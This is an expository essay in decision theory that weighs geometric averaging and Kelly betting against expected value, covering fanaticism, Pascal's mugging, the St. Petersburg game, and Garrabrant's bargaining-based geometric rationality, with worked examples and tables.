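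Let C be extinction, with a value of zero. Any gamble that could end in C has a geometric expectation of zero, so it is worse than B, however good or likely A is. Continuity fails because no gamble between A and C is better than B.

Gustafsson's example of such preferences is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. He argues against these preferences with a variation on the money pump, a series of trades in which someone pays for what she could have kept for free. Suppose she holds a ticket that will almost certainly bring her two candy bars but carries a tiny chance of death. An exploiter offers to remove that chance for a small fixed fee. She pays, and she would pay the same fee if the chance were a billion times smaller, so the exploiter can collect it while giving up almost nothing.

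This is not quite a money pump, because she does get something for her fee. Gustafsson concedes that the principle behind this argument may be less plausible than the one behind his arguments for the other axioms, though he still finds it compelling. Most people's behaviour fits his view, since anyone who crosses a busy road to buy a candy bar accepts a small chance of death to get it.

A worse problem with the plain geometric rule is that any gamble with a chance of extinction has a geometric expectation of zero. A 1% chance of extinction with a 99% chance of doubling the population therefore ties with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of doubling it, which Harwood calls deeply unintuitive. Such ties violate independence as well as continuity. For example, a geometric averager prefers a world of two billion people to a world of one billion, but is indifferent between them if each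 comes with a 1% chance of extinction.

### Ranking by the chance of zero

Harwood's repair is to treat extinction as a tiny surviving fraction ε of the population, compare two gambles by the ratio of their geometric expectations, and see what happens to the ratio as ε shrinks to zero. Suppose the first gamble has a chance p of extinction and otherwise multiplies the population by a, while the second has a chance q of extinction and otherwise multiplies it by b. The ratio is

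(a^(1 − p) × ε^p) / (b^(1 − q) × ε^q) = (a^(1 − p) / b^(1 − q)) × ε^(p − q).

If p is larger than q, the ratio goes to zero and the second gamble wins, while if p is smaller, the ratio grows without limit and the first wins. The values a and b matter only if p equals q, in which case the gamble with the larger value wins. When ε is one in a million, the gamble with a 1% chance of extinction in the pair that tied before already has a geometric expectation about 1.5 million times that of the other.

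The repaired rule thus ranks options first by their chance of zero and uses the geometric average only to break ties. It satisfies independence again but still violates continuity. Two real plans hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of extinction, so a planner who follows the rule will nearly always pick the plan with the lower chance, without using the geometric average.

Harwood tests geometric averaging on an extreme choice. One option will certainly shrink the population to 0.1% of its size. The other carries a 10^−100000 chance of extinction and otherwise makes the population as large as anyone likes. Someone who averages geometrically must choose the first option. They would also accept any loss short of extinction to reduce the chance of extinction by any amount, however small.

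Averaging geometrically rules out every chance of disaster, however small, only if the disaster is valued at zero. Suppose eight billion people are alive and the risky option leaves one survivor if it goes wrong and all eight billion if it goes right. A geometric averager would accept up to a 30% chance of disaster to avoid the certain loss of 99.9% of people. (Someone maximizing the expected number of people would accept up to 99.9%.) If the disaster leaves no survivors but she values it at a billionth of a person, she still accepts up to about 16%. If she values it at zero, she refuses even a 10^−100000 chance. One survivor couldn't continue the species, so leaving one survivor is about as bad for the future as leaving none, yet the rule accepts up to a 30% chance of the first and no chance of the second.

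Harwood finds this behaviour somewhat counterintuitive, but no more absurd than letting a tiny chance of a vast gain outweigh an almost certain loss, as expected value does. That may be so, but a planner can avoid the absurdity of geometric averaging by never scoring an outcome at exactly zero.

### Negative values and the choice of zero

Some outcomes, such as a future full of suffering, may be worse than nothing, and geometric averaging doesn't work with negative values. With equal chances of outcomes worth 9 and −4, the geometric expectation is √9 × √−4 = 6√−1. This is an imaginary number, which is neither larger nor smaller than any real number, so the planner can't compare the gamble with other options.

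She could avoid this by adding a constant to every value until they were all positive. This wouldn't affect an expected-value maximizer's decision. Carlsmith (2022) points out in *On expected utility, part 2* that adding any constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by any positive number, doesn't change which option comes out best. But adding a constant can reverse a geometric averager's decision.

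Suppose someone who maximizes geometric expectation must choose between a certain outcome worth 40 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 90. The gamble's geometric expectation is √(10 × 90) = 30, so she takes the certain 40. If 100 is added to every outcome, the certain outcome is worth 140 and the gamble √(110 × 190), or about 145, so she takes the gamble. She is indifferent when 35 is added and prefers the gamble above that. If 10 is subtracted instead, the bad outcome is worth zero, and no prize is large enough to make her accept the gamble. In every case, the gamble's arithmetic expected value is 10 higher than the value of the certain outcome.

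Money and population have a natural zero, but it is harder to say where zero lies for the goodness of a whole world. If an empty world counts as zero, then worlds with more suffering than happiness have negative value, and the rule can't be applied to them. If the worst possible world counts as zero, then extinction has a positive value, and a geometric averager will accept some risk of it for a large enough gain. Under Harwood's repair, she must also minimize the chance of the worst possible world before considering anything else. And if suffering could always be worse, there is no worst possible world to serve as zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities don't provide a zero either, because their theorem leaves the zero point arbitrary.

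### The captain and the other fleet

Adding people whom a decision can't affect adds a constant to the value of every outcome, just as moving the zero point does. Background independence is the principle that adding the same thing to the outcomes of two gambles should not change the preference between them. Expected value satisfies this principle, but the geometric expectation violates it.

In Harwood's Captain's Dilemma, the last two million inhabitants of a planet flee their expanding star in two fleets of a million each. The fleets head for different parts of the galaxy and lose contact. Then debris cripples half the ships in one fleet, putting 500,000 people at risk. The captain can save 40,000 of them for certain, or try something that has a 10% chance of saving all 500,000 and a 90% chance of saving none. He doesn't know whether the other fleet still exists.

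| Number of people alive in both fleets | Save 40,000 for certain | Try to save all 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, other fleet lost | 540,000 | 550,000 |
| Expected value, other fleet intact | 1,540,000 | 1,550,000 |
| Geometric expectation, other fleet lost | 540,000 | 536,000 |
| Geometric expectation, other fleet intact | 1,540,000 | 1,544,000 |

The captain should gamble whether the other fleet is intact or lost if he maximizes expected value. If he maximizes the geometric expectation, he should gamble if the other fleet is intact and play safe if it is lost, with the threshold at about 322,000 survivors in that fleet. If he thinks the fleet is either wholly intact or wholly lost, he should gamble only if he puts the chance that it is intact above about 76%, so his decision about the people on his own ships depends on how much debris lies along a route hundreds of light years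 away.

Harwood admits that this seems absurd. He compares it to Derek Parfit's objection to average utilitarianism, the view that one should raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. A geometric averager who cares about all sentient life would likewise need to study distant aliens before making decisions about people on Earth. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise the same worry about other views, on which one should reject some long shots however large the prize.

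Harwood responds that people often do care about the background. A conservationist protecting a colony of rare parrots might reasonably change her plans if she learned of another large colony hundreds of miles away. If an oracle told humans that they were alone in the universe, greater caution would seem sensible, and if it reported many similar civilizations, they might feel freer to take risks. The deaths of 100 people also seem worse if they are the last 100 than if billions remain.

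These examples are persuasive, but they are weak evidence for geometric averaging. The conservationist cares about the survival of the species as well as the number of birds, so a colony is worth more to her when it is the only one. Someone who maximizes expected value can agree, by treating the loss of the last colony as much worse than the loss of one among several. Harwood himself insists on separating how good outcomes are from how to average them, and his examples mainly concern the first. The Captain's Dilemma is hard for him because the other fleet changes the answer even though every life counts equally.

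### What the people at risk would choose

Another objection starts from the people whose lives are at stake. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people would arrange a society to maximize expected utility if they didn't know which place in it they would occupy. Carlsmith applies a similar test to a rescue. A thousand people are drowning. One plan is certain to save one of them, chosen at random, and the other has a 1% chance of saving them all. The first plan gives each person a 0.1% chance of living and the second gives each a 1% chance, so all thousand would vote for the second. The geometric expectation of the number saved is 1 for the first plan and 0 for the second, so a geometric averager would choose the first plan against all their votes.

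Another of Carlsmith's arguments for the second plan shows where the geometric averager goes against the people she is trying to help. Suppose the 1% chance is the chance of drawing ball 1 from an urn of 100 balls. Bob, one of the thousand, doesn't care whether the rescuer saves him on ball 1 or on ball 2, since the two are equally likely. So the rescuer can move Bob to ball 2, then someone else to ball 3, and so on until ten people are assigned to each ball. Nobody's chances have changed, but the plan now saves ten people for certain, which is clearly better than saving one.

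A geometric averager can't accept every step. As long as at least one ball would save nobody, the geometric expectation of the number saved is zero. Moving one person to the last empty ball leaves 901 people on ball 1 and one on each of the others, and raises the geometric expectation to about 1.07. She would pay for that move, even though it doesn't improve anyone's chance of survival.

Harwood accepts this as an important criticism, but he notes that the verdict changes when the rest of the population is counted. If the same thousand people share a planet with a million others who are in no danger, the certain rescue leaves 1,000,001 people alive. The gamble has a geometric expectation of about 1,000,010, almost exactly its expected value, so the geometric averager now prefers it, as the voters do. Twenty-seven bystanders are enough to change her mind, though none of them is affected by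 the choice. But if the thousand are the last people alive, she still rejects the plan that every one of them would choose.

Individual and total interests can also conflict when people gamble with their own welfare. Harwood imagines a large society in which everyone can repeatedly bet their welfare on a separate coin with the same odds as the wizard's. Total welfare would grow by about 5% a round if they all bet, but people who maximize the geometric expectation of their own welfare will refuse. If the winners hand half their gains to the losers, each bet becomes a gain of 25% or a loss of 15%. The expected gain is still 5%, but the geometric expectation is now about 3% above the starting level, so the same people will accept.

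## Tiny chances of vast value

Fanaticism is the view that a large enough payoff can make up for any probability above zero, however small. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any finite value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness. Anyone who maximizes expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept fanaticism, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V exceeds v/ε.

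The best-known illustration is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a short dialogue about a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named on a blog. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times his 10 livres at perhaps one in 1,000. He thinks he is much less likely to get 20,000 livres, because he doubts the mugger has that much, so raising the offer doesn't help.

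The mugger then claims magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, so Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

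### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas arrive at much the same bets without using any rule for averaging, though many people conclude from such bets that expected value must be wrong. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and its owner dies that night.

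Each swap looks like a bargain, and the whole series looks mad. The general argument goes like this:

1. Start with any payoff for certain.
2. Suppose a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight enough cut in its probability. Then some prospect with a slightly lower probability is better, another is better than that, and so on.
3. A finite number of slight cuts takes the probability from certainty down to any level above zero.
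4. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, which is fanaticism.

Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore give up transitivity or accept timidity. Under a timid theory, there is some payoff and some pair of almost equal probabilities for which no finite payoff at the lower probability is better than the original payoff at the higher one.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example that makes timidity hard to accept. A raffle gives a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Engineers alter the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. A second alteration raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 alterations, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid in this case does not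 rank the original raffle below the final one. It therefore cannot rank every alteration as an improvement, even though each one, when the machine runs, almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is true, or at least more plausible than its denial. He gives little weight to how wrong it feels, because people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

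One of his arguments concerns scale. Suppose no prize, however large, makes a one-in-a-million chance of winning it better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some prize would make that chance better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying every payoff by 1,000 can change which option is better, although the choice has the same structure. If no prize would make it better than any sure benefit, even a trivial one, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no benefit at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

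Another argument concerns events that the choice can't affect. Suppose a machine will draw a number from 1 to 1,000,000. A planner can save one life for certain, or save two million lives if the number is 1 and nobody otherwise. Strangers in a distant galaxy will save one life fewer than the number drawn. Counting everyone saved, the planner's safe option gives equal chances of every total from 1 to 1,000,000. The long shot gives equal chances of the same totals, but with 2,000,000 in place of 1,000,000.

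The two lists differ only in their largest number. Stochastic dominance is the principle that a prospect gets better if one of its outcomes improves while the probabilities stay the same, so the long shot is better here whatever the planner's attitude to risk. The strangers' existence therefore commits a planner to accepting a long shot that he or she would otherwise refuse. Wilkinson calls this an Egyptology objection, since the unaffected events could just as well have been in ancient Egypt, and he also has a version in which they are independent of the planner's gamble. He finds it more absurd for the choice to depend on such events than to accept fanaticism. The Captain's Dilemma exposed the same fault in geometric averaging.

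### What a geometric averager demands

Geometric averaging can lead someone to turn down some long shots, but not if the payoffs grow fast enough. Suppose the devil's customer has already lived 70 years and maximizes the geometric expectation of her total years. She stops after 1,001 swaps, with a 37% chance of 10^1001 more years, because another factor of ten now adds too little to the logarithm to make up for a 0.1% cut in the probability. But if each swap after the ten-year ticket squares the number of years instead, the gain in the logarithm from winning at least doubles each time, and she takes all 50,000 swaps.

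The mugger can do the same. Let the planner start with value v. The mugger demands a cost c, and with probability p she gains Δ instead of losing c. She accepts if

(v + Δ)^p × (v − c)^(1 − p) > v.

Raising both sides to the power 1/p and solving for Δ gives the threshold that Harwood derives:

Δ > v × [(v/(v − c))^((1 − p)/p) − 1].

Under expected value the condition is only Δ > c × (1 − p)/p. With a starting value of 100 and a one-in-a-million chance, the two rules demand these gains:

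| Cost | Gain needed under expected value | Gain needed under the geometric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 172 |
| 1 | about 1 million | about 10^4367 |
| 50 | about 50 million | about 10^301,032 |
| 100 | about 100 million | no finite gain is enough |

To give up 1, the geometric averager would require a payoff with more than 4,000 digits. That number is finite, so if value has no upper limit, the mugger can promise more and she will hand over the 1. Harwood describes the rule as less susceptible to such offers but "not totally immune". The rule is still fanatical whenever losing leaves her with something. If Pascal expected 10,000 more happy days and averaged them geometrically, though, Bostrom's mugger would have to raise his offer to a number of days with about 434 billion digits.

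The threshold depends mainly on how the share of the starting value given up compares with the chance of success. In the table's first row the two are equal, and the rules' thresholds differ by less than a factor of two. When the share is much smaller than the chance, the thresholds are nearly the same. Suppose the planner averages the number of people alive, and a mugger demands one life out of eight billion for a one-in-a-million chance of creating many more. Expected value requires about a million new lives, and the geometric rule requires about 62 more. The geometric rule therefore gives a planner who takes the whole world as her bankroll almost no protection from a mugger who asks for little.

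Geometric averaging helps more if she trusts larger promises less, as Pascal did before he heard about the magic. Suppose she gives a promise of one million a one-in-a-million chance, and cuts the chance tenfold for every thousandfold increase in the promise. Under expected value, she still pays 1 once the promise passes about a million, because the payoff grows faster than the probability falls. Under the geometric rule, with a starting value of 100, she never pays, because the probability falls faster than the logarithm of the payoff grows. Whether people should have such doubts about their own power to affect vast numbers is a separate question. This defence is unavailable under Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism, which holds the probability fixed while the prize grows.

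### When the planner can choose the stake

Suppose the mugger lets the planner decide how much to hand over and promises b times that amount. The Kelly stake is always less than a fraction p of her wealth, so if the chance that he keeps his promise is one in a million, she hands over less than 0.0001 of her 100, whatever he promises. An expected-value maximizer hands over everything once b exceeds 999,999.

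Under the same rule, she pays 1 in one case and less than 0.0001 in the other because the payoff now scales with the stake. At odds of 10^4367 to 1, handing over 1 leaves her geometric expectation almost unchanged, while handing over 0.0001 raises it by about 1%. Cutting the stake 10,000-fold also cuts the prize 10,000-fold, but the prize still has thousands of digits, and she keeps nearly all her money. If a mugger demands a fixed sum, she can't choose a smaller stake. She can only compare paying 1 with paying nothing, and if the prize is big enough, paying has the higher geometric expectation.

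A minimum investment has the same effect. The Kelly rule limited the safety fund to investing 1% of its $10 million in a company with a 1% chance of success. If the company accepted nothing below $1 million, the geometric rule would favour investing only if the fund's managers expected success to bring a profit of more than about $339 billion. Under the expected-value rule, the threshold would be $99 million.

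The Kelly ceiling also applies to each bet separately. If a million muggers arrive in turn and each takes a millionth of what is left, the planner loses 63% of her bankroll when they are all lying. Accepting that risk isn't necessarily a mistake, because if each mugger independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being honest, there is also a 63% chance that at least one of them is.

### Menger's game

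A famous gamble defeats the geometric rule without any mugger. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and if this happens on toss n she wins 2^n. Toss n has probability 1/2^n, so every possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected value, which is infinite. The geometric expectation of the prize is only

2^(1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2² = 4.

Bernoulli used the logarithm to solve this puzzle in 1738. Beckstead and Thomas trace the reply to Karl Menger, who observed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the puzzle back for any scale of value without an upper limit. For the logarithm, prizes of 2^(2^n) are large enough: 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The base-2 logarithm of the prize is 2^n, so each possible length again adds 1 to the expected logarithm, and the geometric expectation is infinite. A geometric averager with a fortune of one million would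 give up all of it for a single ticket, despite a 15-in-16 chance of ending up with 65,536 or less.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory leads to a game of this kind. Under fanaticism, for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than getting x₀ for certain, then an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than getting x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is then better than every prize it can pay, so whatever a player won, she would gladly swap it for a new ticket. This violates the attractive principle that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other, because the game would have to be better than itself.

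Games with infinite expectations also pose a problem for the Egyptology objection. In an example due to Jeffrey Russell, two distant charities each play a St. Petersburg game that saves one life fewer than the standard game at every probability. A coin flip links their results. On heads, the first charity saves one life and the second saves one fewer than twice the standard prize, and on tails the results are swapped. Each charity's game is clearly worse than the standard one, but together they always save twice the standard prize. Replacing both with the standard game therefore saves no more lives, so a fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must also let events her choice doesn't affect change how she ranks her options.

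In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies to this objection and a related one by Goodsell, and maintains that his premises can be defended. It helps him that Russell's case needs a gamble with infinite expected value, whereas the machine that draws one of a million numbers has only finite outcomes.

In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) also suggests that such gambles may matter in practice. He considers the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game with alternating gains and losses, whose expected value can come to any total depending on the order in which one adds the terms. If there is any chance above zero that someone will one day play it for moral stakes, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Wilkinson doubts that people must allow for that chance, but he argues from a model of humanity's long-term spread that it is undefined anyway.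 Risk aversion is one way out, though he proposes a new extension of expected value instead. The geometric rule can't evaluate the Pasadena game, because the game's losses have no limit and would fall below any zero point.

### Threats near zero

A geometric averager responds to threats in the same way as to promises. She will give up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ending with exactly zero, and a threat to leave her with slightly more than zero can also make her give up a lot. If the planner with a value of 100 faces a one-in-a-million chance of being left with less than about 10^−4363, she will give up 1 to remove that chance, though removing it adds at most 0.0001 to her expected value.

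The geometric rule is more vulnerable here than expected value, although Harwood treats their faults as mirror images. A logarithm is unbounded both above and below, so if value is unbounded, a geometric averager can be swayed by extreme promises as well as extreme threats, while an expected-value maximizer who treats zero as the worst possible outcome can be swayed only by promises.

Harwood's repaired rule first minimizes the chance of zero. When the bad outcome is exactly zero, the rule no longer fits the definition of fanaticism, but it is open to Wilkinson's argument about scale. It ranks a plan with a 10.0001% chance of leaving one survivor above a plan with a 10% chance of leaving ten billion, if both otherwise leave none.

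### Other ways to refuse the mugger

The usual remedy is a utility function with an upper limit, so that beyond some point the mugger can't offer anything much better. But this also makes people strangely cautious in some cases. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that brings 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second coin brings 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and the first coin is better.

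A limit on value doesn't get rid of long shots either. In another example, the people of a utopia are almost sure that past generations also lived well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the past was good, the world's value is already near its limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it may be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

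Combining a limit on value with the geometric rule gives much more protection than either gives alone. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 10^80 units, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An expected-value maximizer with 100 units would still stake 1 on about a one-in-10^80 chance of reaching that limit. A geometric averager would need a chance of at least one in 18,000. The combination is timid, but only about payoffs near the limit, which few real choices approach.

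Bradley Monton proposes instead that people ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton points out that a person lives only once and won't face enough long shots for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for choices about one's own life, but replies that many people make moral choices, and the wins can make up for the losses across all of them.

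A threshold also requires deciding what counts as one outcome. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless detailed ways those years could go, each very improbable, and ignoring them all would make the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by neglecting only the extreme ends of the range of payoffs, except to break ties. But this rule still implies that saving 10^80 lives with a probability just under the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just over it. The mugger can also still succeed if the victim assigns his promise a probability slightly above the threshold. Kosonen, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, accepts that discounting small probabilities stops Pascal's mugging, but argues that it doesn't defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.

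Christian Tarsney's less demanding proposal requires people only to obey stochastic dominance. As the strangers' rescue illustrates, dominance can rule out more choices when a planner is uncertain how much good exists elsewhere. If that uncertainty is wide enough, she must follow expected value in most ordinary gambles but may refuse when the probabilities are extremely small. One drawback is that the point at which she may refuse depends on her beliefs about things she can't affect. The proposal also permits her to pay the mugger, so it gives no reason why she shouldn't.

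In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2025) shows how hard it is to find such a reason. He considers the claim that some sure improvement is better than shifting some small probability from one outcome to another, however bad the first and however good the second. Suppose a sure gain of 1,000 lives outweighs any one-in-a-million shift, and start with eight billion people alive for certain. Add 1,000 lives to every possible outcome, and move a one-in-a-million probability to an outcome with two billion fewer people. The claim implies that this is an improvement. But after a million such steps, the result is seven billion people for certain, which is worse than the start. Tarsney concludes that anyone who accepts the claim must deny at least one of three principles: that outcomes can always be better or worse, that a sure better outcome beats a sure worse one, or that a chain of improvements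 can't end in something worse than where it began.

In *Against being fanatical*, Birnbaum (2025) responds to arguments like these by questioning how much simple principles should count. He compares building a moral theory to fitting a curve to data, where simplicity is a virtue but can be outweighed, and he would exempt fanatical cases where intuition is strong enough. This reasonably explains why someone might keep refusing the mugger without a theory that explains the refusal. But Beckstead and Thomas's argument applies to any transitive ranking, simple or not, so such a person must still turn down a slightly riskier ticket somewhere in the devil's series, however many years it offers.

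## Giving each possible world its share

The usual argument for the Kelly stake depends on a long run of bets, so it barely applies to someone who will bet only once. In the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) gives an argument from fairness that applies even to a single bet.

Suppose a bettor has $100 and can bet any part of it, at even money, on a coin that he thinks has a 60% chance of heads. After the toss but before he looks, he could be either someone about to see heads or someone about to see tails. Garrabrant treats both as stakeholders in the decision, one with a 60% share and the other with 40%. If the bettor puts everything on heads, his heads-self gets $200 and his tails-self gets nothing. That maximizes expected value, because the heads-self is 1.5 times as likely to exist, so each dollar he gets counts for 1.5 times as much. But it also takes $40 that arguably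 belongs to the tails-self.

If each self bets his share on his own side, $60 on heads and $40 on tails, the net bet is $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake. This reasoning doesn't require the bettor to value money logarithmically or expect another bet.

### Three bettors

Two more people bet on the same coin in the same way. A friend of Garrabrant's also has $100 but thinks the chance of heads is only 10%. Marge has $200 and no opinion of her own about the coin. She thinks Garrabrant and the friend are equally likely to be right, so she puts the chance of heads at 35%. The coin lands heads, and then all three bet on a second toss.

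| Bettor | Starting money | Belief in heads | First bet | Money after heads | Second bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 | $24 on heads |
| Friend | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 | $16 on tails |
| Marge | $200 | 35%, then 53% | $60 on tails | $140 | $8 on heads |

Both times, Marge bets the same as Garrabrant and his friend combined. If all three had staked everything on the likelier side, Garrabrant's and his friend's bets would have cancelled out, while Marge would have put $200 on tails. Under that rule, the result depends on whether the pair counts as two bettors or as one bettor with their average belief. Garrabrant compares this to majority voting, where district boundaries can change the result, and compares Kelly betting to proportional representation.

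The second bets match because winning and losing change how much money each person has the same way Bayes' rule changes belief. Heads was six times as likely on Garrabrant's view as on his friend's, so Marge now trusts Garrabrant six times as much as she trusts his friend. He also has six times as much money, $120 against $20.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this for any number of Kelly bettors who trade with each other. If the market probability of heads is m, a winning dollar on heads returns 1/m dollars. A bettor with wealth w who believes the chance of heads is p puts pw on heads and the rest on tails, so after heads she has pw/m. Since m is the same for everyone, each bettor's share of the money is then proportional to w × p. Bayes' rule likewise multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis. In a simulation, they gave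 100 bettors equal money and random beliefs that never changed. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, the money was spread across the beliefs almost exactly as Bayes' rule would spread probability.

A single planner who divides her money among hypotheses in this way is also guaranteed at least what her best hypothesis has made with its own share, whereas someone who stakes everything on the most likely outcome can lose it all. If the planner starts with 100 hypotheses and gives each the same amount, she will always have at least 1% of what she would have had by trusting the best one from the start.

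Half Kelly fits this picture less well. A half-Kelly bettor in effect gives half his money to the market's view. Suppose he thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, while the market price implies 50%. After one head, Bayes' rule would raise the weight on his view from 50% to 54.5%. Half Kelly resets it to 50%, so he keeps moving money from the view that is winning to the one that is losing. Garrabrant thinks this may still be sensible for people who don't fully trust their own reasoning.

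### Bargaining when bets cost money

The $60 and $40 shares lead directly to the Kelly stake only because the bookmaker takes no cut. Suppose instead that a winning bet on either side earns 95 cents per dollar staked. The two selves' separate bets would then leave $117 after heads and $78 after tails. Because these bets partly cancel out, the selves are paying the bookmaker more than they need to. Both would do at least as well with a single bet on heads of between $17.89 and $22, but they would have to agree on the amount, which determines how they divide the saving.

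Garrabrant has them use Nash bargaining. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If some parties count for more than others, they first raise each gain to the power of that party's weight. This method doesn't require comparing one party's gains with another's. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (December 2025) gives the example of Alice, who is paid in dollars, and Bob, who is paid in yen. One can multiply the dollars by the yen and pick the option with the largest product without knowing the exchange rate.

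Garrabrant sets each self's fallback at having no money. The product is then

(money after heads)^0.6 × (money after tails)^0.4,

which is the geometric expectation, so the selves agree on the Kelly stake of $17.89. This leaves the heads-self with the same $117 as before, while the tails-self gets the whole saving.

Other fallbacks seem just as natural, and they lead to different stakes:

| Fallback for each self | Bet on heads | Money after heads | Money after tails |
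|---|---|---|---|
| No money | $17.89 | $117.00 | $82.11 |
| The result of the separate bets | $20.36 | $119.34 | $79.64 |
| The original $100 | $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

In the last case, the tails-self would veto any bet on heads because he can only lose from it. So the argument yields the Kelly stake only if the selves start from nothing, and it is unclear why they should when the bettor already has $100.

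*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* also derives the Kelly stake from a side payment. Suppose heads pays 2 to 1 and tails pays 1 to 2, with no cut. The tails-self would bet his $40 to win $20. The heads-self pays him that $20 not to bet and puts his own remaining $40 on heads, which is the Kelly stake at those odds. But with the 95-cent coin, the same kind of payment is $38 and leaves a bet of $22, so the heads-self gets the whole saving instead.

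### Preferring a lottery to its prizes

Nash bargaining can also favour a lottery over every one of its prizes. Suppose two friends have one concert ticket, and each values going at 1 and staying home at 0. If either friend gets the ticket, the product of their values is 1 × 0 = 0. If they toss a coin for it, each has an expected value of one half, and the product is one quarter. Someone who maximizes expected value can never strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes, because the lottery's expected value is an average of the prizes' values.

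A preference like this violates the independence axiom, which the Kelly bettor obeys as long as her money stays above zero. The violations arise when the parties to the bargain want different things.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice would like about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these fit his story:

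| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Value to Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

If California is not an option, Boston wins with a product of 6 to Atlanta's 3. If Bob might get the California job, the couple must decide where to go if he doesn't. Choosing Atlanta gives Alice an expected value of 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 18.0. Choosing Boston gives them 2 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2. So the chance of California changes their choice between the other two cities, which violates independence. The choice changes because Bob's expected value is already so high that it is fairer to favour Alice in the cases where he doesn't get the job.

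No adjustment to the numbers can make this kind of fairness fit the axioms. Suppose the individuals and the group all obey expected utility theory, and the group ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever it is at least as good for everyone, a condition *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto. Harsanyi proved that the group must then maximize a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Because the weights are fixed, whether Alice's gain of 1 from Atlanta outweighs Bob's loss of 2 can't depend on what might have happened in California.

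### The updateless reply

The standard objection to violating independence is that it lets someone exploit the couple. Suppose they plan on Atlanta, and then Bob doesn't get the job. A trader offers to change their plan to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities from scratch, they will pay for a plan they could have chosen for free.

Garrabrant replies that they should turn the trader down. They are updateless, meaning they choose a policy before learning which world they are in and then carry it out, even if they would choose differently starting from what they know now. Accepting Atlanta was part of the agreement that gave Bob an 80% chance of something much better than Boston. Garrabrant adds that even if the job had fallen through before they had discussed the alternative, they could still go to Atlanta, because that is what they would have agreed to.

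This answers the trader, but the couple might have had a better deal. If Bob could pay Alice enough to make up for living in Boston, both might prefer that to Atlanta. Garrabrant assumes no such payment is possible, which is why he made the decision a big one. One can also restore independence by treating "Atlanta after Bob missed out on California" and "Atlanta when California was never possible" as different outcomes. But if any difference in history can make a new outcome, the axiom no longer rules out much.

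*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (2024) offers a tentative example of a stable system that violates independence, and credits the idea to Garrabrant. In an economy, people who care a lot about some event spend money preparing for it, and so have less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes what the economy produces even when the event doesn't happen. Economies have survived despite this, though it isn't obvious that they have preferences.

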